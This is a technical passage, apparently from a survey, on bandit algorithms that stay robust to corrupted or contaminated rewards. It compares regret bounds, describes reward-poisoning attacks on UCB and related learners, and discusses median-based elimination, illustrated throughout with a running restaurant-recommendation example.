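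Hu and Chen present BARBAT as the solution to the open problem, but Liu and colleagues' paper on policy gradient methods lists a bound of much the same form for CBARBAR, which Xu and Li published in 2021. BARBAT has the advantage of not needing to know T, and Hu and Chen extend it to teams of learners and to learners that can only update in batches. However, its constants are large. With three arms, the first epoch takes about 9,380 rounds, during which BARBAT pulls each arm equally often.

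Liu and colleagues analyse an algorithm without epochs. SAMBA, which Walton and Denisov designed for clean rewards, stores nothing but one probability per arm. The arm with the highest probability is the leader. When the learner pulls another arm i, with probability pᵢ, and observes a reward x, it raises pᵢ by αpᵢx, where α is a step size. When it pulls the leader and observes x, it lowers every other arm's probability by αpᵢ²x/p_leader. The leader's probability is whatever remains. On average, each round changes the probability of a non-leading arm by

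αpᵢ² × (μᵢ − μ_leader)

An arm that is better than the leader therefore gains probability. Suppose corruption has put B in the lead and reduced A's probability to 0.2. With α = 0.1 and uncorrupted reports from then on, A's probability takes about 300 rounds to return to 0.5. From 0.01, it would take about 9,800. Reducing A's probability that far also takes more corruption, and Liu and colleagues show that the learner needs at most about 4C/Δ rounds to undo a total corruption of C.

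SAMBA's regret grows as log T, while BARBAR's and BARBAT's grow as (log T)². Liu and colleagues call SAMBA asymptotically optimal, but this is true only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant, because the corruption term is C/Δ and the lower bound is of order C. The step size α must be below Δ/(μ_best − Δ), which is about 0.167 for the restaurants, so setting it requires some advance knowledge of the gap. The bound for clean rewards is K(log T)/(αΔ) plus a constant. Since α has to shrink with the gap, the first term grows as 1/Δ² when gaps are small. For the three restaurants, that term is at least 1,650, which is more than the regret of picking at random.

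### Tsallis-INF and the self-bounding argument

Zimmert and Seldin started from the adversarial side. Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF keeps an estimated total loss Lᵢ for each arm and divides each observed loss by the probability of the pull. The difference lies in how it turns these totals into probabilities:

probability of arm i = 4 / [η(Lᵢ − x)]²

The learning rate η in round t is 2/√t, so the probability of pulling arm i is t/(Lᵢ − x)², where x is the number below all the losses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After 2,500 rounds, the restaurants' expected total losses are 750 for A, 1,000 for B and 1,500 for D. With those values, x is about 699, and the learner pulls A with probability 97%, B with 2.8% and D with 0.4%. If corruption had instead left A's total 100 above B's, the learner would still pull A with a probability of about 11%, enough to keep collecting evidence on it.

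The inverse square produces the right amount of exploration. By round t, a bad arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δt, so the learner pulls it with probability roughly t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Adding this up over T rounds gives (log T)/Δ² pulls, each losing Δ, for a regret of (log T)/Δ. Pulling the arm much more often would lose more reward, and pulling it much less often would make the learner too likely to favour the wrong arm. Zimmert and Seldin show that related rules with other powers achieve this balance only when the gaps are known.

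Their proof for corrupted rewards combines two inequalities. The first holds for any learner and is half of the earlier conversion between clean and observed regret:

observed regret ≥ clean regret − 2C

The second is specific to the algorithm. If wᵢ is the probability of arm i in round t, then, apart from smaller terms,

observed regret ≤ c × sum over rounds and suboptimal arms of √(wᵢ/t)

where c is a constant. Clean regret is the sum of Δᵢwᵢ over the same rounds and arms. Without corruption, the two regrets are the same number R. Writing R as 2R − R, and using the upper limit for 2R and the exact sum for the R subtracted from it, gives

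R ≤ sum of [2c√(wᵢ/t) − Δᵢwᵢ]

Each bracket is at most c²/(Δᵢt) for any wᵢ, because Δᵢwᵢ eventually grows faster than √wᵢ. The sum of 1/t over the rounds is of order log T, so R is at most of order S, the sum of (log T)/Δᵢ over the suboptimal arms. This is the self-bounding argument, which works because pulling bad arms often would push the regret above the algorithm's own upper bound.

With corruption, the same steps use only a fraction θ of the first inequality and give a bound on observed regret of order S/θ + θC, for any θ between 0 and 1. The best θ is 1 when C is small, which gives S + C, and about √(S/C) when C is large, which gives √(S × C).

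Unlike BARBAR and BARBAT, Tsallis-INF has constants small enough to give a useful bound over 10,000 rounds. A version with lower-variance loss estimates keeps observed pseudo-regret below 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16 against any adversary. For the three restaurants that is about 639, so clean regret is at most 639 + 2C. If C is below about 180, this bound is less than the 1,000 that the learner would lose by always pulling B.

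The logarithmic guarantee requires a single best arm before corruption. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that only their proof needs this condition. Hu and Chen list a later algorithm of the same family, by Jin and colleagues, that does not need it.

### Comparing the guarantees

The bounds below leave out constants. Sums run over the suboptimal arms, Δ_min is the smallest gap, and S is again the sum of (log T)/Δᵢ.

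| Algorithm | Regret bound | Kind of regret | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination, from Lykouris and colleagues | log(KT) × Σ (KC + log T)/Δᵢ | Observed | Knowing T |
| BARBAR | KC + Σ log²(KT)/Δᵢ | Clean | Knowing T |
| BARBAT | C + Σ (log T)(log KT)/Δᵢ + K log(1/Δ_min) log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min | Clean | Nothing further |
| SAMBA | C/Δ_min + K(log T)/Δ_min | Clean | A step size small enough for the gap, and a single best arm |
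| Tsallis-INF | S + √(S × C) | Observed; add 2C for clean | A single best arm |

For the three restaurants with C = 100, the part of the formula that depends on corruption is 4,000 for layered elimination (before multiplying by log(KT)), 1,000 for SAMBA, 300 for BARBAR and 100 for BARBAT. For Tsallis-INF, it is 111 for observed regret and 311 for clean regret.

The algorithms ranked differently when Liu and colleagues ran simulations with 100,000 rounds. They used nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9, corruption budgets from 1,000 to 5,000, and four corruption schedules. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, although its lead shrank as C grew. In another test, with a budget of 3,000 used in the middle of the run, SAMBA's regret with ten arms was about 1,050, compared with about 3,600 for BARBAR and about 3,300 for an algorithm from the online mirror descent family, which includes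 Tsallis-INF.

These results are weaker evidence about worst cases than about ordinary performance. The timing of the corruption was fixed by a schedule and not adapted to each algorithm. In the nine-arm runs, SAMBA's step size was 0.05, well below the limit of 0.125 for those means. BARBAR also cannot have used its published constant, which would have made it pull ten arms equally often for more than 73,000 rounds and lose far more than 3,600.

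Running time differed even more. One run took 0.7 seconds with BARBAR, 2.3 seconds with SAMBA and about 29 minutes with the mirror descent algorithm, which is slow because it solves an optimisation problem in every round. Zimmert and Seldin report that for Tsallis-INF a standard numerical method finds x in very few steps, so much of that time may come from the implementation.

### When C reaches the order of ΔT

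Suppose a learner's clean regret is guaranteed to be at most C. Each pull of B loses Δ, so the learner can pull B at most C/Δ times. With a budget of C = 100, that is 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds. With a budget of C = 1,000, which equals ΔT, the learner can pull B in every round and still satisfy the guarantee.

The actual bounds reach this point at smaller budgets. Converting Tsallis-INF's guarantee to clean regret adds 2C, which reaches 1,000 at a budget of 500. SAMBA's C/Δ term reaches 1,000 at a budget of 100, even with a constant of 1. The proof for BARBAR multiplies C by about 500 for each suboptimal arm, so with two such arms a budget of 1 is enough. Better proofs could raise some of these budgets, but not beyond the limit set by the swapping attack. At a budget of 500, that attack makes A and B look identical throughout, and no learner can guarantee fewer than 5,000 pulls of the wrong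 one. A longer run raises all these budgets, but that helps only if C grows more slowly than T.

Zimmert and Seldin's guarantees for observed regret also have a turning point. When C is large, one bound grows as √(S × C), while the worst-case bound, of order √(KT), holds at any level of corruption. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are equal when C is KT/S, which for the three restaurants is about 244, roughly a quarter of ΔT. Past that point the guarantee on observed regret stops growing, but clean regret may keep rising with C. The turning point shrinks in proportion to the gaps, so if both gaps were a hundred times smaller, it would be at a C of only about 2.

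A small gap matters less when the only goal is a high total reward. With a gap of 0.01 and a clean regret of 100, the learner may choose the wrong restaurant in all 10,000 rounds, but the site ends up with only 100 fewer satisfied visitors. A small gap matters much more to an editor who has to name the best restaurant at the end.

### Choosing one final arm

Zhong and colleagues study the editor's problem, in which the learner has T pulls, then names one of L arms and is judged only on that choice. Their algorithm, Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking (PSS), has a parameter u that sets how quickly it eliminates arms. It divides the pulls into ⌈log_u L⌉ equal phases (the brackets mean rounding up). In each round it pulls one of the surviving arms, chosen uniformly at random. At the end of a phase it ranks the arms by their average rewards from that phase alone and keeps about one in u of them.

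With eight restaurants and u = 2, PSS has three phases and cuts the number of restaurants from eight to four, then two, then one. With u = 8, it has a single phase and picks the restaurant with the highest average. Unlike BARBAR, PSS drops arms permanently, so each phase must be long enough to outweigh the corruption.

The theorem says that, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in T, the gap of the chosen arm is at most 8C⌈log_u L⌉/T. The choice must then be the best arm if

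C/T < Δ/(8⌈log_u L⌉)

where Δ is the gap of the second-best arm. For eight arms, a gap of 0.10 and 10,000 pulls, this allows a budget of up to about 41 at u = 2, and anything below 125 at u = 8. Fewer phases help because each one is longer, so the same corruption has less effect on its averages.

A useful guarantee requires a small failure probability as well as a corruption budget within these limits. If all seven other restaurants are 0.10 behind the best, the theorem's bound on the failure probability is above 1 at 10,000 pulls, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls to 5% at about 970,000 pulls for u = 8 and 3.4 million for u = 2, when the permitted budgets are about 12,000 and 14,000 respectively. In a long run with eight arms, a single phase always has the lower bound. Halving can be better with 32 arms if most of them are far behind, because it soon stops pulling them.

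Above the threshold, the guarantee weakens gradually. For the three original restaurants, with u = 3 and total corruption of up to 2.5% of T, the chosen restaurant's gap is at most 0.20. In a long enough run, the editor may therefore name B but will almost certainly not name D.

No algorithm can identify the best arm reliably once C/T exceeds 2Δ. Zhong and colleagues prove this with two worlds that look the same to the learner. In one, the corrupter lowers the best arm's mean by 2Δ, which puts it Δ below the runner-up. In the other, the lower rewards are uncorrupted and the runner-up is the best arm. Over a long run, any learner names the wrong arm in one of these worlds with probability close to one half or higher. With a gap of 0.10, this attack requires total corruption of slightly more than 20% of T, while PSS at u = L tolerates up to 1.25%. The swapping attack lowers the 20% figure to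 about 5%, because it makes the two leading arms look identical with about Δ/2 of corruption per round. PSS at u = L is therefore within a factor of about four of the best possible threshold.

Sequential Halving, an older algorithm, also halves the field in each phase, but it pulls the arms on a fixed schedule, whereas PSS pulls them at random. A corrupter that knows the schedule can use its whole budget in the rounds when the learner will pull the best arm. Zhong and colleagues show that a budget only slightly above 2ΔT/(L log₂ L) then makes Sequential Halving fail at least half the time in a long run. With 32 arms, this threshold is ΔT/80, while PSS with u = 2 tolerates any budget below ΔT/40. With eight arms, the attack on Sequential Halving needs a larger budget than PSS is guaranteed to withstand, so the two theorems do not prove an advantage for PSS in that case.

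Zhong and colleagues tested this kind of attack against PSS with u = 2, Sequential Halving and a method that pulls every arm equally often on a fixed schedule. The main tests had 32 arms, 2,000 pulls and 100 trials per setting, and PSS identified the best arm most often in every setting. All three methods did worse with more arms and better with a larger gap, even though the corrupter's budget grew with the gap. The budgets were very small. With a best mean of 0.4 and most other means at 0.2, the corrupter could change only about two or three rewards per run. Even a few changes have a large effect on Sequential Halving, because its first phase pulls each arm only about 12 times.

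## When corruption is chosen after the arm is pulled

A corrupter that acts after the learner pulls an arm wastes none of its budget on rewards the learner never sees. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that large systems often choose arms, collect rewards and update the policy in separate modules. Anyone who tampers with the data between modules already knows which arm each reward belongs to.

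Wang and colleagues use a measure, here called C_pull, that counts only changes to the rewards of pulled arms. It is never larger than the corruption budget C and can be far smaller.

### A cheap attack on UCB1

Suppose a rival wants the site to send its visitors to restaurant B. When the learner pulls A and the reward is a one, the rival changes it to a zero two times in seven, which lowers A's mean observed reward from 0.70 to 0.50. B is now the apparent best arm. Under the same idealisation as before, UCB1 pulls B about 8,830 times in 10,000 rounds, A about 870 times and D about 305 times. The rival changes only about 174 rewards, and the learner's clean regret is about 970.

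In a run of a million rounds, UCB1 pulls A only about 2,500 times, so the same attack takes about 500 changes. Clean regret rises to nearly 100,000. The attack needs less than three times as many changes, although the run is a hundred times longer.

The total corruption is the average change per pull of A multiplied by the number of pulls of A. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls an arm that looks inferior only about log T times, so the total corruption also grows as log T. UCB1 is efficient on clean rewards because it soon stops trying arms that look bad, and this also benefits the rival.

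A harsher attack requires even less total corruption. If the rival turns every reward from A into 0, UCB1 pulls A only about 45 times in 10,000 rounds, and about 31 changes are enough. The change per pull is larger, but the number of pulls falls with the square of the observed gap. Raising B's rewards would require much more corruption. As Jun and colleagues note, a successful attack makes the learner pull the promoted arm in almost every round, so the rival would have to keep changing rewards nearly every time.

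### From known means to unknown algorithms

The rival in this example knows the restaurants' means, but Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker doesn't need to. Their attacker picks a target arm and leaves its rewards unchanged. When the learner pulls any other arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a margin that allows for chance error in the averages.

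They proved that this attack works against ε-greedy with an exploration probability that falls as 1/t, and against a version of UCB. Total corruption that grows only as log T makes either algorithm pull the inferior target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In one simulation with two arms and a gap of 0.10, ε-greedy pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. In another, UCB pulled the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds.

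These attacks were designed for particular algorithms. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the algorithm. The attacker sees the clean rewards, so it can estimate how far each arm's mean lies above the target's. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts a cautious upper estimate of that difference from the reward. Any learner that achieves logarithmic regret then treats the target as the best arm, and the total change to the rewards is again only about log T. In simulations against UCB, this attack required a much larger total change than the one Jun and colleagues had tailored to UCB.

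Liu and Shroff also considered a site that collects data all day and updates its algorithm at night. The attacker can then wait for the whole day's data and calculate the smallest set of changes that makes its target arm rank first. In their 1,000 trials, each with five arms, 1,000 rounds of data and the worst arm as the target, every attack succeeded. Relative to the original rewards, the size of the changes was under 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

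*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) reduces the total corruption needed to attack UCB and Thompson sampling to about √(log T). The attack makes each non-target arm trail the target by a margin that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. After about ½ log log T pulls, the margin exceeds any exploration bonus the arm could receive by round T, so the learner doesn't return to it. In simulations with a million rounds, the learner never pulled the better arm more than twice. With a gap of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the attack on UCB used a total corruption of 2.4, against 129.4 for the attack of Jun and colleagues.

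Zuo also proved that a successful attack on UCB or Thompson sampling requires total corruption of at least order √(log T), and that one on ε-greedy requires at least order log T. Attacking ε-greedy requires more because it explores at random, however bad an arm looks, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time the algorithm tries the better arm.

The √(log T) attacks need rewards that can fall without limit. A restaurant's average cannot fall below 0, so UCB1 still tries A about 45 times in 10,000 rounds. The total corruption the attack requires therefore remains of order log T, which is small enough to make the attack a serious threat.

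### Why ΔT is no longer the threshold

An attack that uses 31 units of corruption is consistent with the earlier thresholds, which put the corruption needed to make A and B tie at 500 or 1,000. Those thresholds, which are of order ΔT, count the rewards that every arm would have shown in every round. The attack with 174 changes leaves nearly all of A's 10,000 potential rewards untouched, and their mean is still about 0.683. It reverses the order of the arms only in the learner's records, which contain 870 of those rewards.

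In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu and colleagues describe two equivalent ways to distinguish weak and strong corrupters. In the first, a weak corrupter sets the size of its change before seeing the pull, and a strong one sets it afterwards. In the second, every corrupter plans for all the arms before the pull, such as "if the learner picks A, subtract 0.20; otherwise, change nothing". Waiting to see the pull gives no advantage, because the plan already covers every arm. The two kinds of corrupter then differ only in how one calculates the total corruption.

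The plan against A has a C of 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, where C adds up the largest planned change in each round. Against UCB1, its C_pull is only 174, because C_pull adds up only the changes actually carried out. The attack therefore does not contradict the guarantees for BARBAR or Tsallis-INF, which are stated in terms of C and are too weak to be useful when C is 2,000. A guarantee in terms of C_pull is stronger than the same formula in terms of C, because C_pull is never larger than C.

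The two measures can also coincide. UCB1 is as predictable as arm elimination, so a corrupter can predict when A will be pulled, commit to changes only in those rounds, and keep C down to 174 as well. Liu and colleagues prove that predictability can increase regret in linear bandits with d features. Apart from the usual term of order d√T, the best possible regret from corruption is of order √d × C if the learner randomises, but it can reach order d × C for every deterministic algorithm. Their own algorithm draws each action at random from a distribution that is fixed within a phase. It would lose the advantage of randomising if it took actions in the same proportions but in a predictable order.

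A learner cannot use randomisation to hide a pull from a corrupter that has already seen it. When corruption is measured by C_pull, the best possible corruption term for linear bandits is d × C_pull, whether or not the learner randomises.

### Hiding the good arm among K arms

For ordinary bandits, the corresponding penalty is a factor of K. Suppose one of ten arms always gives 1 and the other nine always give 0. An attacker with a budget of 100 turns the good arm's first 100 rewards into zeros. Every arm then looks the same until the learner pulls the good one for the 101st time. If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the ten, the learner pulls bad arms at least 450 times on average before it sees its first 1.

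A corrupter that had to commit before a random draw would need to zero the good arm in every round to keep it hidden, so a budget of 100 would last only 100 rounds. The attacker pays only when the learner reaches the good arm, and the pulls of the other nine cost it nothing. In general, the attack can force a regret of order K × C_pull. Wang and colleagues combine this with the ordinary cost of learning from clean rewards to obtain a lower bound of roughly

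Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + K × C_pull

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms.

### Keeping A in play with wider intervals

A learner that knows a limit on C_pull can match this lower bound up to constant factors. Wang and colleagues use arm elimination with the wider confidence intervals of Lykouris and colleagues, adding C_pull/n to the radius after n pulls. This still prevents A from being eliminated, because changes totaling at most C_pull shift the average of n rewards by at most C_pull/n, whatever the attacker knows and whenever it acts.

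The extra width also delays the removal of bad arms. To drop an arm with gap Δ, the learner needs about (log T)/Δ² pulls to outweigh chance and about C_pull/Δ pulls to outweigh the attack. Each pull loses Δ, so the arm adds about (log T)/Δ + C_pull to the regret. Over all K arms, the second term adds up to K × C_pull. The earlier analysis by Lykouris and colleagues had a term of C/Δ for each arm, which is ten times as large when the gap is 0.10.

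For the three restaurants and a million rounds, a rival facing UCB1 can turn all of A's rewards into zeros with a total corruption of about 53, causing a clean regret of about 100,000. Elimination with intervals widened for a budget of 53 has a regret of about 2,050, even if the rival uses the whole budget on A. With honest reports, the wider intervals raise regret only from about 1,470 to about 1,870. But if the attack exceeds the budget, the algorithm may drop A permanently.

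### Why an unknown budget costs more

BARBAR and BARBAT do not need C as an input, and their regret on clean rewards still grows as (log T)². No algorithm can do the same when the corruption is chosen after the arm is pulled. Wang and colleagues use an earlier theorem that a learner with regret R on clean rewards can have regret proportional to T under an attack whose total corruption is only of order R.

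The two-worlds argument shows why. Suppose that in a world without an attack, A has a mean of 0.50 and the learner's regret is R. Each pull of A loses 0.10, so the learner pulls A at most 10R times. In the attacked world, A's mean is 0.70, and the rival lowers it by 0.20 to 0.50 whenever the learner pulls A. The learner sees the same feedback, so it again pulls A at most 10R times, and the total corruption is at most 2R. In the other rounds, the learner loses at least 0.10 each time.

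Liu and Shroff concluded that no bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean rewards can survive this kind of attack. A learner can withstand larger attacks if it accepts more regret when there is no attack. For example, a learner with regret of √T on clean rewards might withstand attacks of size less than about √T. If its regret bound has the form √T plus a power of C_pull, that power must be at least 2, because some attack of size √T can cause such a learner regret of order T.

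Wang and colleagues give two algorithms for an unknown budget. One of them, PE-WR, eliminates arms in phases that double in length. It starts by assuming an attack budget of about √(T/K) and later halves that assumption each phase. Once the assumption falls below the true budget, PE-WR may drop A, but the remaining protection ensures it keeps some arm nearly as good. The regret from this mistake is of order K × C_pull².

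MS-SE-WR instead runs about log₂ T copies of elimination, each assuming a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on). A second bandit algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one to use. The table gives the regret bounds and omits constants and, for unknown budgets, logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Attack budget | Bound on clean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider intervals | Known | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + K × C_pull |
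| The same, with a limit on how long it tries to separate arms | Known | √(KT log T) + K × C_pull, or √(KT(log T + C_pull)), depending on the limit |
| PE-WR | Unknown | √(KT) + K × C_pull² |
| MS-SE-WR | Unknown | K × C_pull × √T, or √(K × C_pull) × T^(2/3), depending on the second algorithm |

When the budget is unknown, the best algorithm depends on the size of the attack. Ignoring constants and the number of arms, PE-WR has the lowest bound up to a C_pull of about T^(4/9), which is 464 when T is one million. Its guarantee stops being useful at about √T, or 1,000. The T^(2/3) version of MS-SE-WR has a weaker bound for small attacks, but it remains useful up to about 10,000.

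Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms against the attack of Jun and colleagues over 200,000 rounds. They used ten arms with means from 0.90 down to 0.45, and attack budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. When the learner knew the budget, elimination with wider intervals had sublinear regret, while the earlier algorithms did poorly. When the learner did not know the budget, the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues worked well without an attack but failed at a budget of 9,000, where only MS-SE-WR still had sublinear regret.

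These results cover one standard attack, and a different attack could do more damage. The smallest nonzero budget, 3,000, is far above √T (about 447), so PE-WR's theorem gives no guarantee at any of the three nonzero budgets. The other two, 6,000 and 9,000, also exceed T^(2/3) (about 3,420), beyond which neither version of MS-SE-WR has a useful guarantee.

### Exploring at a constant rate

Zuo handles unknown budgets differently, giving up sublinear regret and aiming instead to collect at least a 1 − ε share of the best possible reward, apart from a term that grows more slowly than T. The simpler of Zuo's two algorithms usually pulls the arm with the highest average, and pulls each other arm with constant probability ε/K.

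With ε at 0.03, each of the two restaurants that seem worse gets 1% of the pulls, so A gets about 10,000 pulls in a million rounds even if it looks bad throughout. To keep A's average below 0.60, the rival has to subtract a total of more than 1,000 from A's rewards, compared with about 53 in the attack on UCB1. Once the learner has identified A as the best, it loses an average of 0.004 per round by exploring B and D, or about 4,000 over the whole run. This is more than UCB1 loses on honest reports but far less than the 100,000 it loses under attack.

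The total corruption the attacker needs now grows in proportion to T, so any attack budget that grows more slowly eventually runs out. Zuo's second algorithm also keeps exploring, but it more often picks arms whose averages are close to the highest. In Zuo's simulations, a learner that explored more found the better arm sooner but then lost more reward by continuing to try the worse one.

### Rarely chosen actions in linear bandits

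Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards have a weakness when corruption is chosen after the pull. Exp3 divides each observed loss by the probability of pulling that arm, so if arm A had a probability of 0.01, changing its observed loss from 0 to 1 adds 100 to its estimated total loss. A corrupter that commits before the pull has only a 1% chance of causing this increase, so each unit of corruption adds 1 on average. One that waits until the learner has pulled A adds 100 per unit.

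*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* tackles this problem for linear bandits whose true rewards may also change from round to round. Its algorithm, CRW-FTRL, replaces division by the probability with an estimate that limits how far one observation can move each action's value. It also adds a correction to offset the remaining errors. For general action sets, this gives a regret of order

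d√T + d × C_pull

up to logarithms. Liu and colleagues had obtained √(d³T) + d × C_pull and left open whether anyone could improve the first term. The new bound reduces it by a factor of √d, or ten when there are 100 features, and matches the lower bound.

The result holds only if the learner knows the attack budget. For general action sets, the algorithm also replaces the set with a finite grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of features d, which makes the algorithm impractical when d is large. Whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same rate remains open.

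An algorithm from 2022 already achieves that rate when the reward function is fixed, even if the available actions change from round to round. It gives less weight to more uncertain observations, so an attacker gains less by corrupting feedback on a rarely tried kind of action. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) treats this rate as optimal but notes that most such work assumes noise in which extreme values are very rare. The paper studies corruption together with heavy-tailed noise, where an uncorrupted reward can be extreme enough to look corrupted.

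## Assuming a limited share of bad observations: medians and other robust averages

In the contamination model of Altschuler and colleagues, each reading is false with a probability ε that must be below one half. False readings can take any value and can occur throughout the run, so no fixed corruption budget bounds the total corruption.

Plain averages fail under this model. If 99 readings average 0.70 and the hundredth is one billion, the average is about ten million. The median, the middle reading in order of size, moves only to a neighbouring reading, and it would move just as far if the false value were 2. The difference can be large even when rewards are bounded. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of an academic salary survey, with salaries ranging from zero to a million dollars. False answers from 10% of respondents could shift the average by roughly $100,000 but would probably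 shift the median much less, because most salaries lie fairly close to it. They therefore rank arms by their true medians and measure gaps between medians.

Scores of zero and one are too coarse for comparing A and B by their medians, because both medians are 1. Suppose instead that diners give scores on a finer scale, and each restaurant's honest scores are spread evenly over a range of width 0.6, from 0.40 to 1.00 for A, 0.30 to 0.90 for B and 0.10 to 0.70 for D. The medians are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. A fault in the recording system can replace a score with any number.

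### The bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose one score in eleven (about 9.1%) is false. If all of B's false scores are very high, they fill the top of the sorted list, and the middle of the list falls at the 55th percentile of the honest scores instead of the 50th. B's observed median is 0.63. If the false scores are all very low, the observed median is 0.57.

The learner cannot correct for this because it does not know whether the false scores are too high or too low. Altschuler and colleagues show the problem with evenly spread rewards like these. Suppose B's recorded scores are spread evenly from 0.27 to 0.93. The honest scores could run from 0.27 to 0.87, with false scores filling the range above 0.87, or from 0.33 to 0.93, with false scores filling the range below 0.33. B's true median is 0.57 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The observations are identical in both cases,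 as in the two-worlds argument, so even unlimited data leave the median uncertain by 0.03 in either direction.

This remaining uncertainty is the unavoidable bias, U. For a broad class of distributions it is at most

U = s × ε/(2(1 − ε))

where s measures how thinly the honest rewards are spread around their median. For evenly spread scores, s is the width of the range, here 0.6. If half the diners gave about 0.2 and the other half about 0.9, there would be almost no scores near the middle, and a little contamination could move the median from one cluster to the other. The class excludes such distributions, and it excludes 0/1 rewards for the same reason.

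### The effective gap

In the worst case, contamination lowers the best arm's median by its full bias and raises a rival's by the rival's full bias. What remains is

effective gap = Δᵢ − (U_best + Uᵢ)

| Contamination rate | Bias per restaurant | Effective gap of B | Effective gap of D | Pulls needed to separate A from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Baseline |
| 9.1% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6.25 times as many |
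| 14.3% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | No number is enough |
| 16.7% | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.18 | No number is enough |

The number of pulls grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the factor is (0.10/0.04)² = 6.25. For a learner that pulls A and B equally often and must choose correctly with 95% probability, the bound of Altschuler and colleagues gives about 1,260 pulls of each arm without contamination and 7,890 with a bias of 0.03.

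With a bias of 0.06, contamination can put B's observed median above A's, and no algorithm can guarantee choosing A. The site can still rule out D, so it risks losing 0.10 per visitor but not 0.30. Even when the effective gap is negative, the observed order may still be correct, since the false scores may lower both restaurants' medians equally.

Altschuler and colleagues remark that contamination from one common source doesn't change the order of the arms' medians. This is true if the arms' distributions have the same shape, but can fail otherwise. Suppose one arm's scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.1 centered on 0.60, and another's over a range of 0.6 centered on 0.59. If one score in eleven on each arm is a huge false value, the first arm's observed median is 0.605 and the second's is 0.62, so the worse arm appears better.

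In this example, medians tolerate more contamination than averages. Contamination above 9.1% could reverse the order of A's and B's averages, even if every false score had to lie between 0 and 1. Their medians stay in the same order with up to 14.3% contamination, whatever the size of the false scores.

These figures hold for both the oblivious and the prescient adversary. The prescient adversary knows every true reward, but this does not help it because it cannot choose which scores to replace. The malicious adversary can choose, so it replaces only scores above A's median with very low ones. The resulting bias is s × ε, up to twice as large as under the other two adversaries. At a rate of one in eleven, the bias is 0.055 per restaurant, which is enough to make B's effective gap slightly negative.

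### Eliminating arms by their medians

The elimination algorithm of Altschuler and colleagues first pulls every arm a set number of times, because their guarantee for medians requires a minimum sample size. It then runs ordinary arm elimination on the medians, with a margin that covers only chance error.

The algorithm makes no allowance for bias when it compares arms. It doesn't need to if the effective gap is positive, because A's observed median then stays ahead of B's even under the worst contamination, leaving chance aside. Widening the intervals to allow for bias could prevent the algorithm from ever telling the arms apart. With a bias of 0.03 per restaurant, A's observed lead might be only 0.04, and intervals widened by 0.03 each would never separate. The drawback is that the algorithm gives no warning when the effective gap is negative, and may then drop A at its usual confidence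 level.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of pulls is the initial sample plus the sum of 1/(effective gap)² over the inferior arms. Altschuler and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound from known results for clean bandits. A contaminated problem with a gap of 0.10 can produce the same observations as a clean one with a gap of 0.04. An algorithm that solves the contaminated problem must therefore also solve the clean one, which is known to take on the order of 1/0.04² pulls.

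Some faster algorithms for clean rewards do not carry over to contaminated rewards. They can drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives, because the small losses from successive replacements add up to a small total. Under contamination, each replacement can add another bias, so the total loss may be much larger.

### When the median prefers the worse arm

Ranking arms by their medians can also give the wrong answer when no feedback is corrupted. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The second arm has the higher mean, 0.8, but its median is 0. A learner that maximises the median chooses the first arm and loses 0.3 in expected reward per round, or 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

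A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards a fixed share of the readings at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end gives the second arm an average of 0.75, still above the first arm's 0.5. At 30% the arms tie, and beyond that the trimmed mean ranks the worse arm higher, as the median does.

Trimming can fail when prizes are rarer. An arm that returns 20 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0 also has a mean of 0.8, but trimming 5% from each end removes nearly every 20. No other estimate can solve this if the contamination rate is 4%, because an arm that always returns 0 would produce the same readings if all its false values were 20. The learner therefore needs some information about the clean rewards to rank arms by their means.

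### Tails, symmetry and a known rate

A limit on the variance restricts how much rare rewards can add to a mean. The prize arm has a standard deviation σ of about 3.9. If σ is at most 0.5, the rarest 4% of rewards can shift the mean by only about 0.10. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), which deals with learning over many steps, gives a trimmed mean of n readings an error of order

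σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n))

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The second part shrinks with more data, but the first does not. Stronger assumptions reduce the first part. Sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a bell curve, allow a much smaller bias, and rewards that follow a bell curve exactly allow a smaller one still. The last column below leaves out the unknown constants in the first two rows.

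| Assumption about clean rewards | Estimate | Bias that remains | With σ = 0.5 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² | Trimmed mean | Order σ√ε | 0.05 |
| Sub-Gaussian | Trimmed mean | Order σε√log(1/ε) | 0.011 |
| Gaussian | Median | σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) | 0.006 |

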